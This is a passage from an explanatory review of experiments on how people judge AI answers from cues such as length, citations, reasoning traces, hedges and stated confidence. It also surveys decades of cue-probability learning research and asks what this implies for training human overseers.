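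Some of Theta's explanations also contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which makes the share about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation did not contradict itself and 69.7% when it did, even though they could have found all the contradictions without looking anything up. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, which occurred in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

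### Citations

Theta's sources were good, but Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) also tested irrelevant ones in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024, they had 303 people type in ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4, cut to at most three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got addresses from a web search based on the answer, while others got addresses drawn at random from the citations for other people's questions.

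Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They rated answers with random citations lower than answers with relevant ones, but Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust compared with none. Participants could seldom notice the difference, because random and relevant citations looked identical until someone pointed at one. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 pointed at one at least once, but participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%.

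Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked, but the experiment cannot establish whether doubt prompted the check or the check caused the doubt. Where participants had checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra trust that came with a citation therefore seems to have disappeared among participants who checked it.

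Ding and colleagues did not record whether the answers were right, so their results show that people used citations as a cue, but not whether citations helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their "relevant" citations were also weaker evidence than they appeared, because the software found them after GPT-4 had written the answer. For current systems, the earlier measurements by Onweller and colleagues suggest that the presence of a citation is a poor guide, since working, on-topic links often fail to support the claim.

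### Length of the explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, directly varied the length of explanations. They showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, all now old models. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave the answer and the model's confidence but no reasons.

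People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers without reasons. The evidence for the difference between long and short explanations was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it did not. Yet people's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of only 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons. There was moderate evidence that these two figures did not really differ.

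The participants were not specialists, which may be why the extra detail did not help them. When they overruled the AI on multiple-choice questions, their own answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI's answers to the same questions. Someone who knows the subject might be able to use a longer explanation to spot mistakes, because it contains more statements that could reveal one.

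People who trust an answer more because it is long may be favoring answers that are more likely to be wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones. The two findings are not perfectly comparable, because that paper looked at answers whose length was not controlled, while the finding on trust concerns explanations whose length the researchers controlled. But neither study supports treating length as a sign of accuracy.

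A smaller study, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a more complicated pattern. The researchers asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare to judge 15 GPT-5 responses to critical-thinking problems. Each response had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of them, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis intact, so a careful reader could notice that the two did not match.

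The participants caught an estimated 24.5% of short wrong responses, 54.2% of medium-length ones and 30.7% of long ones. They accepted 71.5%, 81.1% and 79.5% of correct responses, respectively. These estimates give a d′ of about −0.1 for short responses, 1.0 for medium ones and 0.3 for long ones. The negative value means that participants rejected correct short responses slightly more often than wrong ones.

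Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot" for catching errors, but the data are too thin for an overseer to rely on this. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of catching errors are 13% to 42% for short responses, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long. The researchers sorted finished responses into thirds by length rather than assigning lengths at random, and each third had, on average, little more than two wrong responses. One unusually obvious error could therefore have raised the medium group's rate. Their statistical model, as they describe it, accounted for differences between questions but not between participants, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

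### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is far more detailed than an ordinary explanation, and it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how people respond to these traces. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, 25 for each version of the material, and gave them problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. They expected participants to understand the explanations but usually be unable to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

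| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this for full traces. Participants who saw a full trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for people who saw the two-sided arguments. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument somewhat better, since that argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though more for the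 right ones.

The sample is too small to settle the matter. Each percentage in the table comes from roughly 100 judgements, so two percentages could differ by about 13 points through chance alone, and by more once we allow for each person having made several judgements. The differences in how often people accepted wrong answers are all smaller than that, including the advantage of the two-sided arguments.

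The participants' ratings are better evidence that traces persuade. After each judgement, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 35.6% of the others. They judged 55.8% of the first group correctly and 66.7% of the second, so feeling that they understood was not a sign that they had judged well. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted it. The measurements of cue validity suggest that people should be more suspicious of long traces, but the researchers did not report whether participants were.

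### Hedges

People treat a hedge as a warning, and hedged answers do tend to be wrong more often when this is measured. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond to hedges with 404 participants, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources. Some worked without AI. The rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw no hedges. In a second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in a third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

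The first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. Participants without AI were 74.2% accurate, at least as good as any other group, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

Hedging improved people's performance even though the researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges prompted people to consult other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own internet search for an estimated 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. According to an exploratory analysis, a hedge in this group raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from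 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right.

This trade was worthwhile only because the AI made so many errors. Suppose people reacted the same way to a system with a 20% error rate. Over 100 answers hedged at random, they would lose about 2.4 correct decisions on the right answers (80 × 0.03) and gain about 1.7 on the wrong ones (20 × 0.084). Hedges would become useful again if they predicted errors to some extent. With hedges like those Sadi and colleagues measured, about 36 of every 100 hedged answers would be wrong at that error rate. People would then gain about 3.0 correct decisions and lose about 1.9.

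Steyvers and colleagues provide newer evidence that people already know how to use hedges. Besides length, they varied whether the AI was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. Each step up raised people's confidence, with Bayes factors above 100 for all three models. The researchers then simulated an AI whose wording matched its internal confidence, measured from the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. In these cases, people told right answers from wrong ones better than another group had with the models' ordinary explanations.

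That other group, of 122 people, had reached an AUROC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. The internal confidence therefore contained information about the models' errors that their ordinary explanations did not convey. People could use more of this information, without any training, once the wording reflected it. The changed wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell a person which answer is better. This limitation matters less to an overseer who can send a doubtful answer to someone else to check.

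Some people don't interpret a hedge as a sign of possible error. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 186 people saw hedged answers, and 102 of them thought the AI had been unable to answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought instead that the system was avoiding liability, following a rule about medical advice or trying to seem more human. Someone who thinks this has a reason to ignore the hedge.

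### Fluency and where these habits come from

There is less evidence about how fluency affects trust than about how length or hedging does, because none of these experiments varied fluency on its own. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, observed people evaluating answers from several anonymized AI models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also tended to merge separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency, into one general impression. However, the researchers also changed the scoring method between rounds, so density may not have been the only cause.

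Psychologists have two explanations for why people find fluent, detailed answers convincing. One is that people have learned to associate fluency and detail with knowledge. Someone who knows a subject can usually talk about it easily and in detail, while someone who doesn't is more likely to hesitate or keep it short. Bluffing at length is hard for most people, and listeners often catch it. In lens model terms, these cues have had some validity in conversations between humans, and people give them similar weight when the speaker is an AI.

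The other explanation is that people tend to mistake the ease of taking in a statement for a sign that it is true. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. The mistake can happen even if the reader has no view about whether good writers are well informed. It may be harder to correct than a mistaken belief about AI, because a reader can know that a system writes smoothly about everything and still find its smooth sentences convincing.

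In their review of earlier psychological research, Kim and colleagues add that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations and often find explanations compelling even when they have little content. Superficial features influence readers more when they lack time or prior knowledge, and an overseer who has an afternoon to approve a long report on an unfamiliar subject lacks both.

### Are these habits mistakes?

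One could argue that these habits are a sensible starting point with a new source, since nobody can check every statement and the same habits work with human speakers. Even a feature that only makes people more trusting can improve their decisions if the source is usually right.

The figures from the Theta experiment partly support this reply. Suppose Theta had been wrong on 20% of questions instead of half, and people had reacted to each kind of response as they did in the experiment. Their accuracy would have been about 58% with bare answers, 65% with sources alone and 66% with explanations. Per 100 answers, people given explanations would have rejected about nine fewer right answers than people given bare answers, and accepted about one more wrong one. Explanations would therefore have helped more than they harmed, unless accepting a wrong answer is roughly ten times as bad as rejecting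 a right one, as it could well be in medicine or engineering. People may also react differently to a more accurate system.

The defence is weaker for an overseer who must pick out the few wrong answers, because this requires cues that differ between right and wrong answers. A language model can explain a false claim in detail as easily as a true one. Training may further weaken the old link between detail and correctness. Developers often tune models on human ratings, and Kim and colleagues point out that people's liking for detail would then shape what the models write. If raters reward detail without checking it, models will learn to supply it whether or not the answer is right.

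Some surface cues still help predict error in AI answers, however. Hedges carry some information about error, and an answer that contradicts itself has something wrong with it, whoever wrote it. People already tend to interpret these two cues correctly, though they often miss a contradiction or don't act on it. Their habit of trusting cited answers is much less useful when almost every answer has citations, and their preference for longer explanations may lead them towards wrong answers. An overseer who ignored all surface features would therefore lose the useful cues too.

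## How well do people learn uncertain cues in the laboratory?

People who are new to AI answers tend to read hedges correctly, but they also trust long explanations, which may mislead them. To improve, they would have to stop trusting length while still heeding hedges. They could learn this from experience if people can work out how valid each cue is by seeing which of their judgements turned out right. Psychologists have tested that ability since the 1950s, using cues unrelated to AI, and have reached very different conclusions about how good people are at it.

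### A typical trial

In 1965 Todd and Hammond showed 72 undergraduates a series of cards, each with a circle that had a straight line across it and a pointer on its edge. The students estimated a number on the back of each card from the size of the circle and the positions of the line and pointer. Those who received outcome feedback then saw the number before going on to the next card. Holzworth (1999), in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, summarises this experiment among 315 publications in the field. Like this one, most of the experiments use a few easily seen cues that each predict the outcome imperfectly, and give the person about a hundred chances to learn which cues matter.

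In other experiments the outcome is one of two events, which is closer to an overseer's choice between accepting and rejecting an answer. The best known is the weather prediction task, which Knowlton, Squire and Gluck introduced in 1994. On each trial the participant sees one to three of four cards with geometric patterns, predicts rain or sunshine, and then learns which it was. In a common version, one card goes with sunshine about 75% of the time, and the others about 57%, 43% and 25%, so even someone who knows these figures will get many predictions wrong.

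### Brehmer's case against experience

Early results were discouraging. In one of the first such studies, published in 1955, Smedslund concluded that people learn from several uncertain cues at once, but slowly and inefficiently, and that some people learn far more than others.

Todd and Hammond then found that showing students how their own use of each cue compared with its validity helped them more than giving them only the right answers (outcome feedback). The comparison combines cognitive feedback with task information. Students who received both the comparison and the right answers did no better than those who received the comparison alone.

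In 1973, Hammond, Summers and Deane gave 30 undergraduates outcome feedback, task information or both. They found, in Holzworth's summary, that outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and also impeded it. The experiment was small, but a 1976 study of 160 undergraduates suggests how the harm could arise. Schmitt, Coyle and King found that outcome feedback made people's judgements less consistent, probably because people react to each miss. For example, an overseer who already gives hedges the right weight might see an unhedged answer turn out to be wrong and trust the next one less, changing a good policy because of bad luck.

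Drawing on work like this, the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued in a 1980 paper, "In one word: Not from experience", that research had not shown that experience improves people's judgements. He attributed the common belief that it does to a mistaken idea of what experience is. An outcome shows whether a judgement was right, but not which rule would have done better. People have to come up with a rule and test it against the evidence, much as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientists do. If they come up with the wrong rules, or test the right ones badly, more experience may not help them.

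In 1974 Brehmer reported five experiments on which rules people try when they have to predict one number from another. People first tried a positive linear rule, in which the outcome rises with the cue. They thought of negative rules less readily, and the earlier they tended to try a rule, the faster they learned it. This preference would make it harder to learn a cue like the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. On one set of maths problems, the model's answers were most accurate when its traces were moderately short, and less accurate when they were shorter or longer.

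He also argued that people look for rules without exceptions. In a 1981 experiment by Kuylenstierna and Brehmer, 32 high-school students had to predict an outcome for which a straight line was the best available rule. Many tried more complicated rules instead, to account for the random variation as well. A year later Alm and Brehmer asked 48 undergraduates to report their rules as they went along, and found that they often returned to rules they had already discarded. Their behaviour was about the same when the cue had a validity of 0.40 as when the outcomes were random. Alm and Brehmer suggested that people may not actually learn cues this weak, and only appear to because they apply a linear rule to everything.

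In the earlier invented table of 100 answers, the rule "hedged answers are wrong and the rest are right" has 28 exceptions: 20 hedged answers that were right and 8 unhedged ones that were wrong. An overseer who expects a rule to always hold will see an exception about once in every four answers, and may well stop using a useful cue.

Brehmer and Kuylenstierna tried several ways of warning people that the task is uncertain, with little success. In a 1976 experiment, participants who were told how large an error to expect even from the best strategy did worse than the others. In four experiments published in 1978, telling people to use a statistical strategy did not improve their performance either. The two researchers concluded that people lack the mental capacity to carry out such a strategy.

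Later evidence suggests that motivation matters as well. In 1986 Arkes, Dawes and Christensen told undergraduates a rule that was right on 70% of trials. Those who expected cash for good judgements used the rule less well than those who expected nothing. People who were told that about 70% was the best anyone could do performed as poorly as people who were encouraged to beat the rule. People did better when they were explicitly warned that abandoning the rule would probably lead to poor results. In a second experiment, people who had expertise in the subject, or thought they had, used the rule less and made more mistakes. An overseer with professional pride and something at stake may therefore find it especially hard to stick to an imperfect cue.

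### Evidence that people learn well

Some early experiments gave much better results. In 1965 Peterson, Hammond and Summers had 57 people make 200 predictions from three cues. According to Holzworth, the predictions correlated about 0.73 with the truth, compared with 0.83 for the best possible weighting of the cues. The ideal weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the participants' weights were 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. Participants relied slightly too little on the best cue and slightly too much on the worst, but they ranked the cues correctly, and their three weights remained clearly distinct after the first 40 trials.

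People may also be able to say what they have learned in tasks like weather prediction, although researchers had claimed they could not. Lagnado and colleagues challenged that claim in 2006 with experiments on a four-cue task, in which participants accurately reported both how the cues related to the outcome and how they were using them. *Learning in a changing environment* reports three further experiments in which participants also showed good insight. If this carries over to AI answers, a manager could learn much about which cues overseers use by asking them.

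However, people who know which cues they rely on may still misjudge how accurate they are. When Armelius and Armelius tested 50 undergraduates on two-cue tasks in 1976, the students' confidence was related to how well they thought they were doing, but not to how well they were actually doing. An overseer could correctly report relying on hedges and still be badly wrong about how many errors that catches.

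Single experiments can support almost any view of this ability, so it helps to look at the whole body of studies. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006. Their working paper covers 259 task environments (a particular set of cues and outcomes in a particular setting), and the version published in 2008 covers 249. The figures from the working paper look respectable:

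- Achievement, the correlation between judgements and the truth, averaged 0.55.
- Matching, which compares the person's weights with the true ones, averaged 0.81, and the median was higher still, at 0.91.
- Consistency averaged 0.80.
- The predictability of the tasks averaged 0.79.

In a typical environment, then, people had weights close to the right ones, and much of their shortfall came from applying those weights unevenly.

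Average achievement also rose with practice, from 0.41 to 0.59 over about 103 trials. Matching and consistency were better in environments that gave people a chance to learn, even after Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences in how predictable the tasks were. These results are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Brehmer's title, but they are compatible with his view that people learn some kinds of relation much better than others.

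Matching fell from an average of 0.88 with two or three cues to 0.71 with more than three. Overseers of AI can see more than three cues in almost any answer, so the lower figure is the better guide for them. People with initial expertise matched no better than novices, although they applied their weights more consistently once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks.

In the meta-analysis, when cues overlapped heavily, people with an opportunity to learn judged much better than people without one. Matching multiplied by consistency was 0.83 with that opportunity and only 0.46 without it. When cues did not overlap, the two figures were nearly the same, at 0.73 and 0.72. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that overlapping cues make learning more effective. However, the figures for heavy overlap come from 12 environments with learning and 13 without it, and these were different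 tasks with different judges. The contrast therefore justifies little more than testing practice on realistic AI answers, where cues do overlap.

### Which feedback helps most?

Karelaia and Hogarth also compared the kinds of feedback that people received. Their averages for achievement were:

| Feedback | Environments | Achievement at the start | Gain with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
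| Outcome feedback | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The group that received task information improved the most, and Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that it is the most effective kind of feedback. The raw averages don't establish this, because that group also started lowest and so had more room to improve. All four groups finished at roughly the same level, between 0.52 and 0.59.

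The regressions are more informative because they account for the starting level and for features of the task. In these regressions, task information improved the combination of matching and consistency by about 0.08 to 0.12, while outcome feedback and cognitive feedback showed no benefit. But when Karelaia and Hogarth ran the same regressions on achievement, no type of feedback had a statistically significant effect, so their conclusion depends partly on which measure of success one prefers.

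Experiments that compare kinds of feedback on the same task give it firmer support. In 1973 Nystedt and Magnusson had 12 people predict students' achievement from five test results. Telling them the validity of each test improved their predictions substantially, but telling them how they had been using the tests added nothing. In 1989 Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the research on "cognitive feedback" in the older, broader sense of the term. According to Holzworth, they found that the feedback as a whole improved performance and that task information was responsible for the improvement.

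Some experiments contradict this. In the largest, Castellan (1974) had 972 undergraduates predict one of two events from cues that each took one of two values. No kind of additional feedback improved their performance, and most kinds, including information about cue validities, made it worse. Since an answer either contains a hedge or does not, Castellan's task looks more like AI oversight than tasks with graded cues do.

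*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) offers an explanation. People can usually guess the direction of a graded cue, such as a test score. When a cue is either present or absent, they may not know whether its presence is a good or a bad sign, and a list of validities may not make that clear. In three experiments, extra feedback did improve performance on tasks like Castellan's when it helped participants work out the direction of each cue. For AI answers, this suggests that telling an overseer "a hedge makes an error more likely" could be more useful than giving them a correlation coefficient.

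In the 1980s, Wigton, Patil and Hoellerich found some support for outcome feedback when they taught medical students to diagnose urinary tract infections from simulated cases. Students who saw the weights they gave each sign next to the correct weights learned faster. Students who received only the correct diagnoses also improved their use of the most important signs, but changed their use of the lesser signs very little. Outcome feedback may therefore be enough to teach an overseer the strongest cue, but not to adjust the use of several cues at once.

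Random variation in the outcomes seems to be much of the problem. In a 1977 dissertation, Howson gave everyone complete instructions about a task, then varied the feedback during practice. People performed worse with ordinary outcomes, which included random variation, than with no feedback. "Calculated" feedback, which was apparently the answer the correct rule would give, improved their performance. The equivalent in AI oversight would be to tell an overseer who accepted a plain, short, unhedged answer that accepting it was right given the cues, even though the answer turned out to be wrong. Few workplaces would think of giving such feedback, and it would be fair only if the overseer knew that the answer's content could not reasonably be checked.

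### Replacing the judge with a formula

If people weight cues fairly well but are worse at applying those weights consistently, an analyst can keep the weights and remove the inconsistency. The analyst fits a regression that predicts a person's past judgements from the cues, then uses it in place of the person. The regression always gives the same answer for the same cues. Psychologists call this method bootstrapping (statisticians use the word for something unrelated). Fitting the regression requires the person's judgements but not the correct answers.

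In the lens model equation, the formula's accuracy is matching multiplied by the predictability of the task. Karelaia and Hogarth report an average of 0.64 for the formulas, compared with 0.55 for the people themselves. They add that a proper test would apply each formula to new cases, which most of their data do not allow.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked at 35 studies of realistic judgement tasks in which people received no feedback. They also found that formulas based on people's own judgements did better than the people overall, but results varied widely. When 98 psychology graduate students predicted other students' first-year grades from paper profiles, the correlation with actual grades was 0.17 higher for the formulas than for the graduate students. When ten clinicians estimated IQ from Rorschach inkblot test results, the clinicians'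 correlations were higher than their formulas' by 0.14 and 0.17 in two comparisons.

A person can do better than a formula built from their own judgements by using information the formula leaves out. The overseer in the earlier worked example reached an achievement of about 0.22, while a formula built from that overseer's judgements would reach 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3). If the overseer also knew enough about the subject to notice wrong dates and impossible doses, their achievement would rise to about 0.39, and the formula's would stay at 0.27. In this example, C, the part of the equation that represents such knowledge, has to be only slightly above 0.09 for the person to do better than the formula.

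The averages in Karelaia and Hogarth's data fit this account. The formula's advantage was 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts, who showed more knowledge beyond the listed cues. But Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the advantage depends on expertise. A fixed rule for which answers to check is likely to beat case-by-case impressions of the same surface cues when overseers cannot judge the content. When they can, the rule is better used to choose what they look at, leaving them the decision.

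If someone has already marked a large sample of answers right or wrong, a regression on those answers can estimate the true weights, so there is no reason to copy a person's. With enough data, the regression will predict at least as well as any formula built from a person's judgments.

### Cues that nobody has pointed out

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers tell participants what the cues are, but overseers of AI have to find some cues themselves. For example, no one told readers of the KPMG report that endnotes with quotation marks were more likely to be real.

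In two studies reported in *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments* (Klayman, 1988), 36 college students learned to predict the behaviour of a computer graphic, which depended on four to six cues. The students did not know about several of these cues at the start. They discovered cues from outcome feedback alone, which is more than much of the earlier research suggested they would do. They did better when they could design their own trials than when they watched trials chosen by the computer. Klayman thinks that random error in the outcomes may make discovery harder, but students still discovered cues when it was present.

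Freedom to experiment does not always help. In a 1987 dissertation summarised by Holzworth, Kamouri had people learn about business from a collection of past cases. Those who watched the cases in a fixed order later made more accurate and more consistent predictions than those who picked cases by their cues. Holzworth's summary reports no difference between these two groups in how well they knew the relations between cues and outcomes. Those who picked cases by their outcomes did worst on all three measures. The cues were already on display, so people did not have to find them. Together with the earlier result, this suggests that experimenting helps people find a cue but may not help them use cues they already know about.

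Much like Kamouri's last group, people who use AI often learn about its errors from cases picked by outcome, in this case collections of striking mistakes. Someone who reads 50 wrong answers and sees that 30 were long learns nothing about how many right answers were long. An overseer would do better to have all of a day's answers checked and look at the right ones as well as the wrong ones.

### Cues that mean the opposite of what people expect

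People learn a cue more easily when it means what they already think it means. Scholten showed this in *The True Nature of the Congruence-Incongruence Effect and Varying Learning Trajectories*, using a modified weather prediction task with 258 participants across two experiments. In the first experiment, the cues were four faces and participants predicted "truth" or "lie". Trustworthy faces went with truth for one group and with lies for another, and the second group was less accurate and took longer to settle on a good strategy.

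Earlier experiments used labels for the same purpose. In 1981 Adelman compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback, again in the broad sense that includes task information. Cognitive feedback worked better when the names of the cues gave no hint about their validity. The two worked equally well when the names hinted at it correctly, presumably because participants already knew much of what they would have learned from cognitive feedback.

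Hedges are one of these easy cues to AI error and length is one of the hard ones, so outcome feedback alone may improve an overseer's use of hedges well before it corrects a mistaken trust in length.

Direct instruction can speed up the correction. Students in several experiments had great trouble learning cues with a negative relation to the outcome. But when Sniezek, Dudycha and Schmitt explained such a relation to students in detail in 1978, performance improved greatly, and the students could use the rule at once. The rule was easy enough to apply, but students had not thought to look for it. These experiments have not shown that an explanation also removes a gut preference, such as one for fluent prose.

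### Cue weights that change midway

Peterson, Hammond and Summers also tested what happens when the weights of cues change. They had 29 nurses make 200 predictions from three cues with outcome feedback. For the first 100 trials, the true weights were two thirds, one third and zero. Then, without a break, the first and third cues swapped weights. The nurses had ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 trials. After the swap, they did not rank them correctly until the third block of 20, so relearning took two to three times as long as the original learning.

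*Learning in a changing environment* also found that people responded to both sudden and gradual changes in cues, with no sign that they handled the two differently. They adapted better than Brehmer's account, in which people stick to their favourite rules, would suggest.

A cue that loses some of its validity may be harder to handle than a reversed one, because it still works part of the time. In 1973 Dudycha, Dumoff and Dudycha trained students on a single cue whose validity then fell from 0.895 to 0.634, or rose from 0.634 to 0.895. Students relied on the cue too much after the fall and too little after the rise. The amount of information they received about the change made no systematic difference. In 1977 Castellan and Swaine changed the validities of the cues on each of five successive days, and their 27 participants adapted faster as the days went on. People may therefore get better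 at relearning if they have to do it often.

### How poor is the learning?

The pessimists and the optimists disagree partly because they use different standards. Peterson, Hammond and Summers compared their participants' weighting of the cues with the best possible weighting and found the two were close. Brehmer looked at whether people understood the task as statistical, and mostly they did not. Both findings can be true of the same person, since someone looking for a rule without exceptions can still arrive at roughly the right weights.

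The tasks also differed. People did well with two or three fairly strong cues that pointed the expected way, but badly with weak cues, cues that pointed the opposite way, and curved relations between cue and outcome. Irrelevant cues also hurt performance. When Castellan added them to a task in 1973, the harm shrank over 400 trials but did not disappear, and it was greatest when the useful cue was moderately valid.

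People will probably be poor at learning the validity of many cues in AI answers, though this is not true of all cues. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues measured had a correlation with error of about 0.18, less than half the validity at which Alm and Brehmer found no genuine learning. In 100 answers like those Sadi and colleagues studied, an overseer would see about 17 with hedges, and about 11 of those would be wrong. If hedged answers were wrong only as often as unhedged ones, about 7 would be. An overseer who doesn't notice four extra errors in 100 answers isn't necessarily a poor learner, because even a statistician would need roughly 240 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18.

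Task information avoids this problem because someone else has already collected the 240 answers, but it cannot raise the cap. If an overseer learned the validity of those hedges perfectly and used nothing else, their judgements would still correlate only 0.18 with the truth.

Overseers have a better chance of learning strong cues. On open-ended maths problems, output length separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.757 or more in all eight models that Althoubi tested. Laboratory participants have learned cues of that strength within a session or two, even from outcome feedback. Many people take length as a good sign, so they would probably learn this cue faster if someone told them at the start that longer outputs are more often wrong.

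## Do people learn to read AI answers when they are told which were wrong?

Several recent experiments give people the same kind of outcome feedback as the older laboratory work, but with an AI system in place of cards and test scores. People learned something in nearly all of them, mostly how far to rely on a particular system. The clearest case of learning a cue in the answer itself involved a single number.

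### Learning what a confidence score means

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied a single cue, the AI's stated confidence. They had 200 people each watch 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, an AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right, was told immediately whether it was, and earned a cent for a correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could beat guessing only by learning how the AI's confidence related to whether it was right.

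Li and Steyvers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions, which differed in the scores that went with right and wrong answers. The AI was right half the time in all four.

| Version | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
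| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In the standard version, participants at first accepted 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. By the last ten trials they accepted 90% and 18%. Their d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, so they had not merely become more cautious. Participants with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. People can evidently correct for a system that overstates its confidence, as long as it does so consistently.

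The reversed version was much harder. Participants started out worse than guessing because they trusted high scores. Accuracy rose to 69%, but 44% of participants did not meet Li and Steyvers' criterion for learning, which was getting more than 60% of the last 20 trials right. The 44% is a rough figure because someone guessing would meet the criterion about 13% of the time, and someone with a true accuracy of 70% would fail it about 23% of the time. But fewer than 15% failed in each of the other versions, and the gap fits the older finding that people have trouble with cues that mean the opposite of what they expect.

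### How the learning might work

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model that has two rules. The first turns the AI's stated confidence into the participant's own estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. The second adjusts the first rule after every outcome.

The formula works in log odds. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which comes to 0 for 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the participant's estimate, then

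ln(v/(1−v)) = b + w · ln(c/(1−c))

This is a straight line with intercept b and slope w. The intercept is baseline trust, and a higher b makes every answer seem more likely to be right, whatever its score. The slope is confidence sensitivity, which measures cue use. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a bad sign.

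The adjustment is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to explain conditioning. Let g be 1 if the AI turns out to be right and 0 if it turns out to be wrong. The prediction error is δ = g − v, the gap between what happened and what the participant expected. Then

new b = b + α_b · δ

new w = w + α_w · δ · ln(c/(1−c))

The two α's are learning rates, which set how far one outcome moves each number. Li and Steyvers estimated them separately for right and wrong answers.

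Take a typical participant who has just started with the overconfident AI, with b = 0.62 and w = 0.55. The AI reports 90% confidence. The log odds of the participant's estimate are 0.62 + 0.55 × 2.2 = 1.83, so v is about 0.86. The answer turns out to be wrong, and δ is −0.86. After wrong answers in this version, the average learning rates were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so

new b = 0.62 − 0.46 × 0.86 ≈ 0.22

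new w = 0.55 − 0.05 × 0.86 × 2.2 ≈ 0.46

If the AI now reports 90% confidence again, the participant puts the chance that it is right at 77%, down from 86% before the error. For an answer with 50% confidence, the participant's estimate falls from 65% to about 56%. The error has mainly lowered the participant's trust in the AI as a whole and only slightly changed how much weight the participant gives its confidence score.

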